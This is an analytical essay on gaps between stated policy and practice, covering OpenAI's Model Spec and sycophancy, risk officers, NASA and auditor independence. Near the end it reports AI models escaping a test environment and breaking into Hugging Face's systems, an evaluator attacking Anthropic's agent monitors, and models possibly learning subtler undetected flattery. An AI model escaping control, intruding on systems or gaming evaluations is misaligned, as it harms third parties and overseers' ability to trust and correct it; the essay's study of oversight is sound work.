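Policy–practice decoupling is researchers' term for a gap between an organization's policy and its conduct. The term doesn't cover a company that breaks a rule by mistake, or before it has had time to put the rule into effect.

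### Policies that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt departments, programs and policies because outsiders expect them. Having them makes an organization look responsible, which helps it attract money and support even if they do nothing for its work. Following them closely can interfere with that work, so the organization keeps them on paper and lets its staff work differently.

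This arrangement lasts only if nobody examines it closely, and Meyer and Rowan observed that such organizations set vague goals and avoid collecting figures on their results. Their examples were hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. They expected this mainly where results are hard to judge, as the results of an AI assistant's advice often are. They didn't consider it fraud, since staff may sincerely believe in the policy and work hard to make things turn out well.

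Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, examined whether companies create these gaps on purpose. They studied 17 multinationals with social-responsibility policies and held 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as activists and regulators. In each industry, they picked at least one company that carried out its policy and one that largely didn't.

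Some companies deliberately neglected their policies. Outsiders couldn't easily see what these companies did, and executives valued the policy more for reducing risk than for winning business. The unit in charge of the policy was part of the communications or corporate relations department. An executive at a food company admitted, "We have received reputation awards but need to change our internal behavior."

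At other companies, the gap between policy and practice was unplanned. Outsiders made conflicting demands, managers disagreed about what the policy required, and local units made their own decisions. A campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China thought that even its headquarters lacked information about conditions there. Only three companies clearly fit each pattern, so the patterns offer clues rather than a reliable test.

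A policy can also fail when everyone follows it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, in which an organization faithfully follows a practice that has little connection to its goal. They consider this more common and more serious than failing to follow a policy, and they expect it to produce complicated internal structures, constant reform and less money for the organization's main purpose. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, question whether researchers now use the term too broadly.

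### A rule without a release test

OpenAI first published its *Model Spec* in 2024. The April 11, 2025 version said that an assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also said that the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" when users ask for feedback on their work.

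The Spec ruled out even white lies. For example, if a user who had cheated on a girlfriend asked whether she would ever forgive them, the assistant was not allowed to promise that she would. Users and deployers could override the rule with an explicit instruction, but the assistant was not supposed to drop it just because someone seemed to want praise.

OpenAI's staff did use the Spec. Agreement with it was one of the reward signals in training, and by February 2025 OpenAI had begun testing models on difficult prompts for each of the Spec's principles. The experts who tested new models by hand had, in OpenAI's words, "internalized the Model Spec". When some of them felt the April update was slightly off, they were applying the Spec's standards to the release decision, even if they didn't cite the rule on flattery.

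But with no release test for sycophancy, the Spec described the right behavior in detail without giving anyone the power to insist on it.

### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This second promise was the most important, because the company had just made the wrong choice in that situation.

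The table compares OpenAI's promises with what it has done since. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a model.

| Promise | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Block launches over bad behavior, even if the only warning is testers' impressions | Unclear, since a blocked launch may leave no public trace |
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
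| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't check this |
| Let volunteers try some models early | Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI had promised a phase that users could opt into |
| Measure better how well models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI published a set of tests in March 2026 |
| Announce even small updates and explain their limitations | OpenAI's release notes describe small changes, such as adjustments to ChatGPT's tone |

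The best evidence of change comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's everyday model scored 0.052, where lower is better.

In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The card doesn't give the starting rate, so the 69 percent drop could be from 10 percent of responses to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The everyday model also gave 44 percent fewer responses with a major factual error, so OpenAI reduced both flattery and errors in the same release.

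But OpenAI didn't let the sycophancy score decide which models it offered. After users protested, it brought back GPT-4o for paying customers, although the older model had just scored almost three times as high as the newer one. Under the Spec, a user has to override the rule explicitly, and picking an old model from a menu is hardly an explicit request for flattery, though OpenAI could argue that these customers had chosen the model's manner.

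OpenAI's push for more daily users in October 2025 would also have made it harder to hold back a version that users liked.

Later cards make it harder to follow OpenAI's progress on sycophancy. The sections on safety, health and hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) give no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still have run the test, since a month earlier it had listed sycophancy among the subjects it assesses. The card also reports tests of emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. OpenAI had added a test for emotional reliance in its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, so at least some of its research on the subject now affects how it evaluates models.

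The release of GPT-5.5 was defensible, but it also shows that OpenAI's promise to block launches leaves the company to decide which bad results count. In one test on typical ChatGPT prompts, the new model seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms, and it released the model while promising to investigate. In another test, on conversations in which users had reported errors, GPT-5.5's responses contained a factual error 3 percent less often.

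### Following the policy and missing the goal

Suppose a retailer promises to put its customers first. It surveys everyone who uses its assistant and adjusts the assistant whenever ratings fall. If customers give high ratings to wrong answers they believe, the adjustments may make the advice worse even though everyone follows the policy. This would be means–ends decoupling, and an auditor who checked only whether the surveys took place would miss it.

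The Alibaba trial shows how this could happen, since ratings rose without a detectable fall in repeat contacts. The retailer might respond as Bromley and Powell would predict, by adding survey questions and hiring people to analyze the answers. That could leave less money for checking whether the assistant is right. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to examine the effects of companies' social-responsibility programs, not only whether companies carry them out. For an assistant, that means comparing its ratings with its error rate.

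A sycophancy test can fail in the same way. Because OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy scores, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, calls the reduction in blatant flattery a large improvement for now but warns that such training could make flattery harder to notice. The A/B results suggest that flattery also fell outside a fixed set of messages, but they don't rule out subtler flattery that OpenAI's measurements missed.

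### Rules that describe the future

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, describes the document as partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the models. It gives four reasons why models fall short:

- OpenAI may have trained a model before it revised the rules.
- Training can teach the wrong behavior by accident.
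- No training can cover every situation.
- A model may learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason, then behave badly in a new situation.

The same article cites the Spec's commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That would rule out flattering people to keep them talking, but outsiders can't verify that the commitment is kept without seeing the reward weights.

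On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most style rules but still tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and said it was testing new ways to teach them the values.

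Meyer and Rowan described promises of reform as one way organizations cope with a gap between their rules and their work. If a company always presents its rules as a target, no single violation proves that it has abandoned them. OpenAI's range of zero to three months gives outsiders something to check. After the April 2025 version of the Spec, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default for almost four months and stayed available to paying customers for ten months. But OpenAI published the range later, so it may not have been aiming for it in 2025.

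Broad values are also harder to enforce than specific examples. One violation listed in the April 2025 version was a reply that praised a user's haiku without mentioning that it broke the traditional syllable pattern, which a tester can check for. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases. The revision's effect will therefore depend heavily on the tests OpenAI builds from it.

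### How do other developers compare?

Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but different practices, so having a rulebook is weak evidence of how a company decides what to release.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its equivalent of the Model Spec, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. Anthropic has also published evidence of Claude's failures. Willison (2026) quotes its study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships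 and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

A company that wanted to hide a gap between its policy and practice would have little reason to publish such figures. But the study examined conversations with a model already in use, so it doesn't show whether a bad result would delay a launch. The figures also can't show whether Claude is more sycophantic than GPT-5, because the two companies scored different conversations in different ways.

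xAI's release of Grok 4.1 shows that a company can test for sycophancy, publish a worse result than before and release the model anyway. As for Google, the two outside benchmarks that rank Gemini as the most and the least sycophantic model can't settle how it compares. A useful comparison would require every developer to run the same test before release and publish the result.

### Do deployers' policies reach their assistants?

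Little direct evidence shows whether deployers' responsible-AI policies change how their assistants behave. These policies matter because a deployer's instructions may override a developer's honesty rules. In one example from the April 2025 Model Spec, a business tells its assistant not to reveal that it is based on GPT-4. Under the Spec, the assistant may claim not to know, though the Spec includes a warning to the business that misleading people may violate OpenAI's usage policies.

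Crilly and colleagues found that some companies carried out their policies even though outsiders couldn't easily check, because executives saw a business opportunity. A tax-software company that sells itself on accuracy might do the same. At one company whose practices had unintentionally fallen short of its policy, the middle managers responsible for carrying it out had often been left out of discussions and training. A bank could make the same mistake if its lawyers wrote a policy on honest AI without ever discussing it with the product manager who writes the assistant's instructions.

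### Decoupling, mistake or delay?

A single bad release can't show why a company broke its own rule. Internal records and later behavior are more informative.

| Explanation | What internal records would show | What would happen once the gap became public |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Staff believed the model followed the rule | A quick correction and a new test |
| Delay | Staff had a plan and a date for applying the rule | The gap closes roughly on schedule |
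| Muddle | Teams had conflicting goals and nobody was responsible for the rule | Some teams improve while others repeat the problem |
| Deliberate decoupling | Leaders knew about the gap and avoided tests or hid the results | New promises but little change in what the company releases |

The April 2025 launch looks most like a mix of mistake and muddle, since OpenAI had no test that could settle whether its testers or its trial results were right. It withdrew the update within days and had trained a less sycophantic model by August. This response counts against deliberate decoupling, though internal records could still change that conclusion.

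The return of GPT-4o that August doesn't fit any of the four explanations well. OpenAI had measured the model's sycophancy and published the score, so it knew about the problem and wasn't hiding it. It openly put some customers' wishes ahead of its own rule, which is stronger evidence than the April launch that the rule mattered little to OpenAI compared with popularity.

OpenAI could show that the May 2025 promise affects what it releases by documenting a single version that it held back because its testers objected, even though that version had won its A/B test.

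## Which internal structures have resisted pressure to please customers?

Internal checks have worked best when the people being checked didn't control the checkers' pay or information. Simply appointing someone to watch for trouble has achieved little. Few researchers have measured how well internal reviews work when they have the power to stop a release.

The pressure can come from customers or from colleagues. Stock analysts, editors and auditors have a reason to please the companies that bring in the money. Bank risk officers and NASA engineers have to resist colleagues who want to meet a profit target or a launch date.

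### Do powerful risk officers make banks safer?

Bank traders and executives can earn large bonuses from investments that pay off in most years but occasionally lose huge sums. The chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the bank, has the job of restraining them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether banks that gave this officer more standing did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

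They studied 72 US banking companies, which together held 78 percent of the industry's assets, and scored each one every year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person ranked as an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
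- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method then combined the six measures into one index. Banks had a chief risk officer in 81 percent of the yearly records, but the officer ranked high enough to be among the five best-paid executives in only 21 percent.

Ellul and Yerramilli were mainly interested in very large losses, which they measured as

tail risk = −(average return on the bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days)

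Average tail risk was 0.047, meaning a typical bank's shares fell by 4.7 percent on the days used to measure it. Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score was associated with about 13 percent lower tail risk the following year, or roughly 4.1 percent instead of 4.7.

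Strong controls had no obvious financial cost. Banks that scored higher on them earned a higher return on assets, and in ordinary years their shares performed about as well as other banks' shares.

However, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers. Some evidence supports this. Banks that had suffered the worst share-price falls in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls in later years, and they didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. Dey and Smith (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, found lower scores on this kind of index at banks with materialistic chief executives. The index may therefore partly measure what a bank's leaders were like.

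A change in the law offered a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large US banks to have a board risk committee, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements:

effect = change in risk at banks that had to act − change in risk at banks that already complied

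Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that altered risk equally in both groups, such as the end of the crisis or other parts of the law. The team also compared banks just above the size threshold for a risk committee with banks just below it.

The new positions made no clear difference to risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary by the same team, reports 120 versions of the analysis. The effect was not statistically significant in 83 percent of them. Risk rose significantly in 14 percent and fell significantly in 3 percent.

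These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk officer's rank and pay, whereas a bank could satisfy the law by appointing someone with little of either. The law did require the officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public filings whether officers did. They cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid in which banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher stock returns during the crisis.

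Risk officers can increase the risks a firm takes. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, argues that they encouraged banks to buy new and complex derivatives. Many wanted to maximize returns for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer that. The study also suggests that other executives felt freer to take risks once their bank had appointed someone to manage them.

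### Why Wells Fargo's risk staff failed

Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer and, from 2011, a board committee on risk, but neither stopped branch employees from opening accounts that customers hadn't authorized. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with a law firm, blames aggressive sales targets and explains why the risk staff did so little about those targets.

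The branches belonged to the Community Bank, a division led by Carrie Tolstedt. The division's risk officer reported to her and had only a secondary link to the central risk department. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, could take concerns to the chief executive and the board, but he couldn't order the division to change anything, and he depended on its risk officer for information.

In 2012 a regional leader, Lisa Stevens, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. Loughlin questioned the division's representatives and was very dissatisfied with their answers. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to him. Loughlin brought the problem to the board in early 2014, but a year later he thought the division had made good progress, and a report to the board lowered the risk rating from "High" to "Medium". The division dismissed another 960 people for sales violations in 2015.

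The division already tracked a figure that could have exposed the problem, the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, a sign that employees were selling accounts people didn't want. Senior managers tolerated this because they feared that stricter standards would also reduce good sales. The chief executive, John Stumpf, relied partly on favorable customer surveys.

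The board also had trouble getting the facts. When its risk committee asked in 2015 how many people the division had dismissed, a presentation mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the much higher total.

Wells Fargo's managers had kept risk staff inside the divisions partly because they believed this had helped the bank through the 2008 crisis. But this structure failed when the risk came from the bank's own sales targets.

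Wells Fargo abolished the product sales goals in its branches and in 2016 moved 4,100 risk employees to the central department. But the share of accounts with real deposits had begun to recover in 2013, when the sales goals began growing more slowly and the bank started to scrutinize sales practices more closely, and it passed 95 percent by 2016. Slower growth in the goals and closer scrutiny may therefore have helped before the new reporting lines could have had an effect.

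*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) criticizes the directors' investigation as "in-house" and independent only in name. The directors had a reason to stress what managers had hidden from them. But they admitted that the bank should have centralized its risk staff sooner, which makes their account of the reporting lines more believable. The case is less useful as evidence about pleasing customers, since the bank was selling them things they didn't want.

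### Separating stock analysts from bankers

At large brokerage firms, analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, while investment bankers earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. These services can conflict because a company would rather not hire a bank whose analyst has told investors to sell its shares.

In 2003, ten of the largest US investment firms settled with regulators, who alleged that bankers had pressured analysts into publishing misleading research. At some firms, bankers could influence how much analysts earned. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion and agreed to cut the links between their research and banking departments. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the settlement and related industry rules had helped. Independent monitors found that firms were generally complying, although some people in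 the industry said analysts and bankers could get around certain restrictions.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of the new rules' effects, found that analysts gave optimistic ratings such as "buy" less often after the rules took effect, and that those ratings became more informative to investors.

Neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common but less informative, and Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations as a whole also became less informative. Many firms had replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one, so an analyst who used to distinguish "strong buy" from "buy" might now give both the same rating. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Kadan concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal".

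The original problem may have done less harm than the settlement implied. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, confirmed that analysts with banking conflicts were too optimistic, especially during the late-1990s stock bubble. But share prices and trading volumes suggested that investors knew about the bias and allowed for it. The stocks' performance over the following year was also unrelated to the conflict's severity.

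Since the settlement, analysts have often labeled a few stocks as their "top picks", and the pressure to please banking clients may now affect which ones they choose. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that these were more likely than other recommended stocks to belong to clients of the firm's bankers. They were also better investments on average, so the label wasn't only a favor to clients. Professional investors could tell the good picks from the bad ones, but ordinary investors couldn't.

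The rules on stock research didn't apply to bond analysts, even though they faced similar conflicts. Regulators encouraged firms to follow voluntary principles for bond research, but the GAO reports that this had "limited success". In 2010, a court loosened the settlement at the request of the firms that had signed it, mostly by removing terms that industry rules already covered.

### Separating editors from advertisers

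Newspapers and magazines have traditionally kept their writers apart from their advertising sales staff. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) tested whether this separation works by studying the mutual funds that publications recommended.

Reuter and Zitzewitz found that three personal finance magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised in their pages. They found little evidence of this in *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. Because a company that advertises heavily might also run good funds, the study adjusted for each fund's costs and past returns and for how much its company advertised overall.

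The newspapers may have had stronger barriers between the two departments. They may also have depended less on fund companies for income, so their editors would have faced less pressure. The study compared what the publications printed but not how they organized their newsrooms, so it can't separate these explanations.

The bias cost readers little. A favorable mention brought a fund more money from investors but didn't predict good returns, and the funds that the magazines would have recommended without bias did about as well as the ones they did recommend. Readers would have had almost no way to discover the bias from their own results.

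Asking editors doesn't help much in finding out whether newspapers resist advertisers. Ruenzi (2015) cites a survey in which 70 to 90 percent of US newspaper editors said they had felt pressure from advertisers, but the overwhelming majority said they didn't give in. That could be true, or editors might protect their reputations even in an anonymous survey. Advertisers also may not need to apply pressure. In a theoretical paper Ruenzi cites, newspapers have a reason to suppress news that would hurt their advertisers' sales, even if the advertisers never check what they print.

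### An authority that could stop a launch

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA, but it found overconfident managers and a safety program that lacked independence and authority.

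The board recommended a separate engineering authority for the shuttle because, as board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal, analyze hazards and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

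An engineer under this arrangement would not have to choose between a safety standard and a launch date, because she would be responsible only for the standard. But she might demand expensive changes that barely reduce risk. SpaceRef published a related criticism of NASA, which had accepted the board's recommendations before comparing them with the other risks it was tracking. Money spent on one safety improvement could not be spent on another that might have mattered more.

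NASA created an Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA (2004) described as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. The agency also gave its chief engineer independent technical authority. But its leaders could still overrule objections. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because they were worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, went ahead, partly because he reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials didn't appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

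The shuttle flew 22 times after the *Columbia* accident without another fatal one, but this is weak evidence that the new arrangements worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68

NASA would probably have had the same record even if nothing had improved. NASA also made technical changes to the shuttle, so even a much longer run of safe flights wouldn't show how much the independent engineers contributed.

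### What happens when polluters stop choosing their auditors?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Factories used to choose and pay the auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing clients. These auditors are external to the company, but their case provides the strongest evidence on how to pay and supervise people who check others.

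In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment on 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them, according to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. For those factories they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
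- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They had an independent agency repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

A simple calculation illustrates why these changes could work. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor a client worth *V* in future profit. A false report would cost the auditor *L* if the agency discovered it, which happens with probability *q*. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest when

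q × L ≥ V

If an honest report would lose the auditor a client worth $1,000, and the agency catches one false report in ten, the penalty must be at least $10,000 to deter false reports. Under random assignment, the factory can't dismiss the auditor for honesty, so the auditor risks losing roughly nothing by reporting honestly and a small penalty is enough.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer factories. The factories responded by reducing their pollution.

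The researchers chose the factories at random, so well-run factories couldn't opt into the better system. But they introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The reform also needed a central fund and a second set of measurements, which a government or company would have to keep paying for.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows how the cases differ on five features. "Pay" includes funding where the structure is an organization instead of a person.

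| Structure | Power to stop a decision | Who the checkers answer to | Pay | Independent measurement | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bank risk officers before 2010 | Not studied | Not studied | High compared with other executives | Not studied | No general requirement to have one |
| Wells Fargo's risk staff before 2016 | None over the branches | Mainly the head of the business they checked | Directors cut the chief risk officer's pay only after the scandal | Weak, since the central staff relied on the division | Required a risk committee and chief risk officer by 2015 |
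| Stock analysts after 2003 | Control their own ratings but not banking deals | Managers outside investment banking | Not set by bankers | Outside monitors and regulators' inspections | A court-approved settlement and industry rules |
| Newspaper editors | Control what they print | Usually managers outside advertising sales | Not studied | No regular check | Mostly professional custom |
| The engineering authority proposed for NASA | Could refuse exceptions to technical standards | Officials outside the shuttle program | Directly from headquarters | Its own hazard analysis | The investigators wanted annual reports to Congress |
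| Gujarat's reformed auditors | None | An outside program instead of the factory | A fixed fee, later with a bonus for accuracy | Random repeat measurements | State pollution rules |

Fairly good evidence supports taking control of checkers' pay away from the people they check. Analysts' ratings and auditors' reports both became more honest after reforms that did this, though each reform also changed other things. A high salary is less clearly helpful. It may give a bank's risk officer more influence, but it could also make the officer reluctant to upset whoever decides the next raise.

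Checkers also need figures that the people they check can't withhold. Loughlin had to rely on figures from the division he was worried about, while the agency in Gujarat could take its own measurements. Good figures don't help much if nobody has to act on them, as Facebook's researchers found when they measured the harm done by reshares.

There is less evidence that a veto works. A survey that Risk.net summarizes alongside *Most banks add ERM heads* found that formal vetoes for risk managers were concentrated among the largest lenders, which used them only as a last resort. Vetoes could be rare because colleagues drop bad plans before anyone has to block them, or because risk managers are afraid to use them. Researchers can't tell which from the number of vetoes alone, but they might be able to from records of plans that people changed after an objection.

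Legal backing seems to help more when it removes a particular source of pressure, such as a banker's influence over an analyst's pay, than when it only requires a company to create a position. Wells Fargo, for example, had the required committee and risk officer while its branch employees were still opening unauthorized accounts.

### Why the successes may be misleading

Structures that have survived are easier for researchers to study. Suppose 100 companies set up independent review teams, 80 quietly close theirs after a few years, and 15 of the remaining 20 teams do good work. Someone who looks only at the survivors will see a success rate of 75 percent, but the rate among all 100 companies may be as low as 15 percent.

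Several of these structures also followed a scandal or disaster, when people would probably have behaved more carefully anyway. Regulators had just investigated the analysts' industry, and the stock market bubble that encouraged analysts' optimism had burst. Even if separating analysts from bankers improved their ratings, a company that made the same change without a scandal or a regulator might see a smaller effect.

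Firms that voluntarily adopt strong controls may already differ from other firms. A chief executive who gives the risk officer a high rank may already dislike large risks, and a newspaper that keeps advertisers away from its editors may be rich enough to lose some advertisers. A less cautious bank or a poorer newspaper that copied the structure would then get only part of the benefit. The Gujarat experiment avoids this problem because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, but nobody has run a similar experiment on risk officers, editors or engineers within a company.

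## Do AI companies have structures of that kind?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have people who can hold back a new model. They mainly guard against catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It is much less clear who could stop the release of an assistant that flatters users or gets more facts wrong.

### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Under the April 2025 version, a group of senior staff reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decisions. In that version, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its Model Spec and usage policies.

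In 2026, OpenAI created a blocking review for a different problem. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Astra models then had to pass "blocking alignment evaluations" before employees could widely use them as coding agents. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. The company can evidently keep a model out of use over a bad test result when it considers the risk serious enough.

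Sycophancy is less prominent in the same system card. None of the seven points in its safety overview concerns sycophancy or factual errors. OpenAI included a section on hallucinations, but the sections on model safety, health and alignment have no heading for sycophancy. The closest tests cover emotional reliance among users under 18 and conversations with simulated users about mental health. OpenAI may still have measured sycophancy, since a system card doesn't have to list every test.

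Outsiders can also slow a launch. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after showing officials what the models could do.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has reported sycophancy results in its system cards since 2025, so it has the measurement that OpenAI lacked when it released HH. But a poor result would not have crossed any of the policy's thresholds, which concerned catastrophic risks.

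Google separates some of its testing from development. According to its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), people outside the development team run safety tests to inform release decisions and keep their test questions from the developers. This prevents the developers from training a model to pass. These tests mostly look for harmful content. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) includes a test of tone, but only for the model's refusals.

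### What happened to the Model Behavior team?

The OpenAI team that had doubts about HH stopped being a separate team a few months later. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into Post Training, the larger group that turns a base model into an assistant. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start a group that would design new ways for people to work with AI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff he wanted the team's work closer to the development of the main models.

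The move could help with sycophancy because researchers who work alongside the people setting the reward weights can object before training starts, when changes are easy to make. But they now answer to the head of the group whose work they may need to criticize, much as Wells Fargo's divisional risk officers did. As reported, the team had no veto under either the old arrangement or the new one.

OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The council advises the company on subjects such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI makes the decisions.

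### Do boards and trusts reach an assistant's tone?

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI's business since the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, a power that OpenAI confirmed in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its concerns included how AI models affect people's mental health. He would not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

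The committee could therefore object to a sycophantic assistant, at least if it expected serious harm. But OpenAI often changes ChatGPT's manner, sometimes twice in two months, and a board committee is unlikely to examine each change. A committee that reviews only major models would have missed a small update like HH.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. Fortune (October 2026) described the arrangement, based on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except board elections. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

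This structure gives public shareholders almost no say, so they could not force Anthropic to make Claude more agreeable in order to raise revenue. It also leaves the founders free to make that change themselves. The trust could elect directors who cared about accuracy, and those directors could replace the chief executive, but that is a very indirect way to influence how Claude responds to a bad business plan.

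Alphabet, Google's parent company, has nothing comparable to the foundation or the trust.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through an interface like the one programmers use, which shows them little about training or internal decisions. Embedded assessors work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial of this approach, in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

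Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

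Those terms are better than METR's previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic didn't block the review or remove anything from it.

The right to redact has mattered more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still tell readers which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

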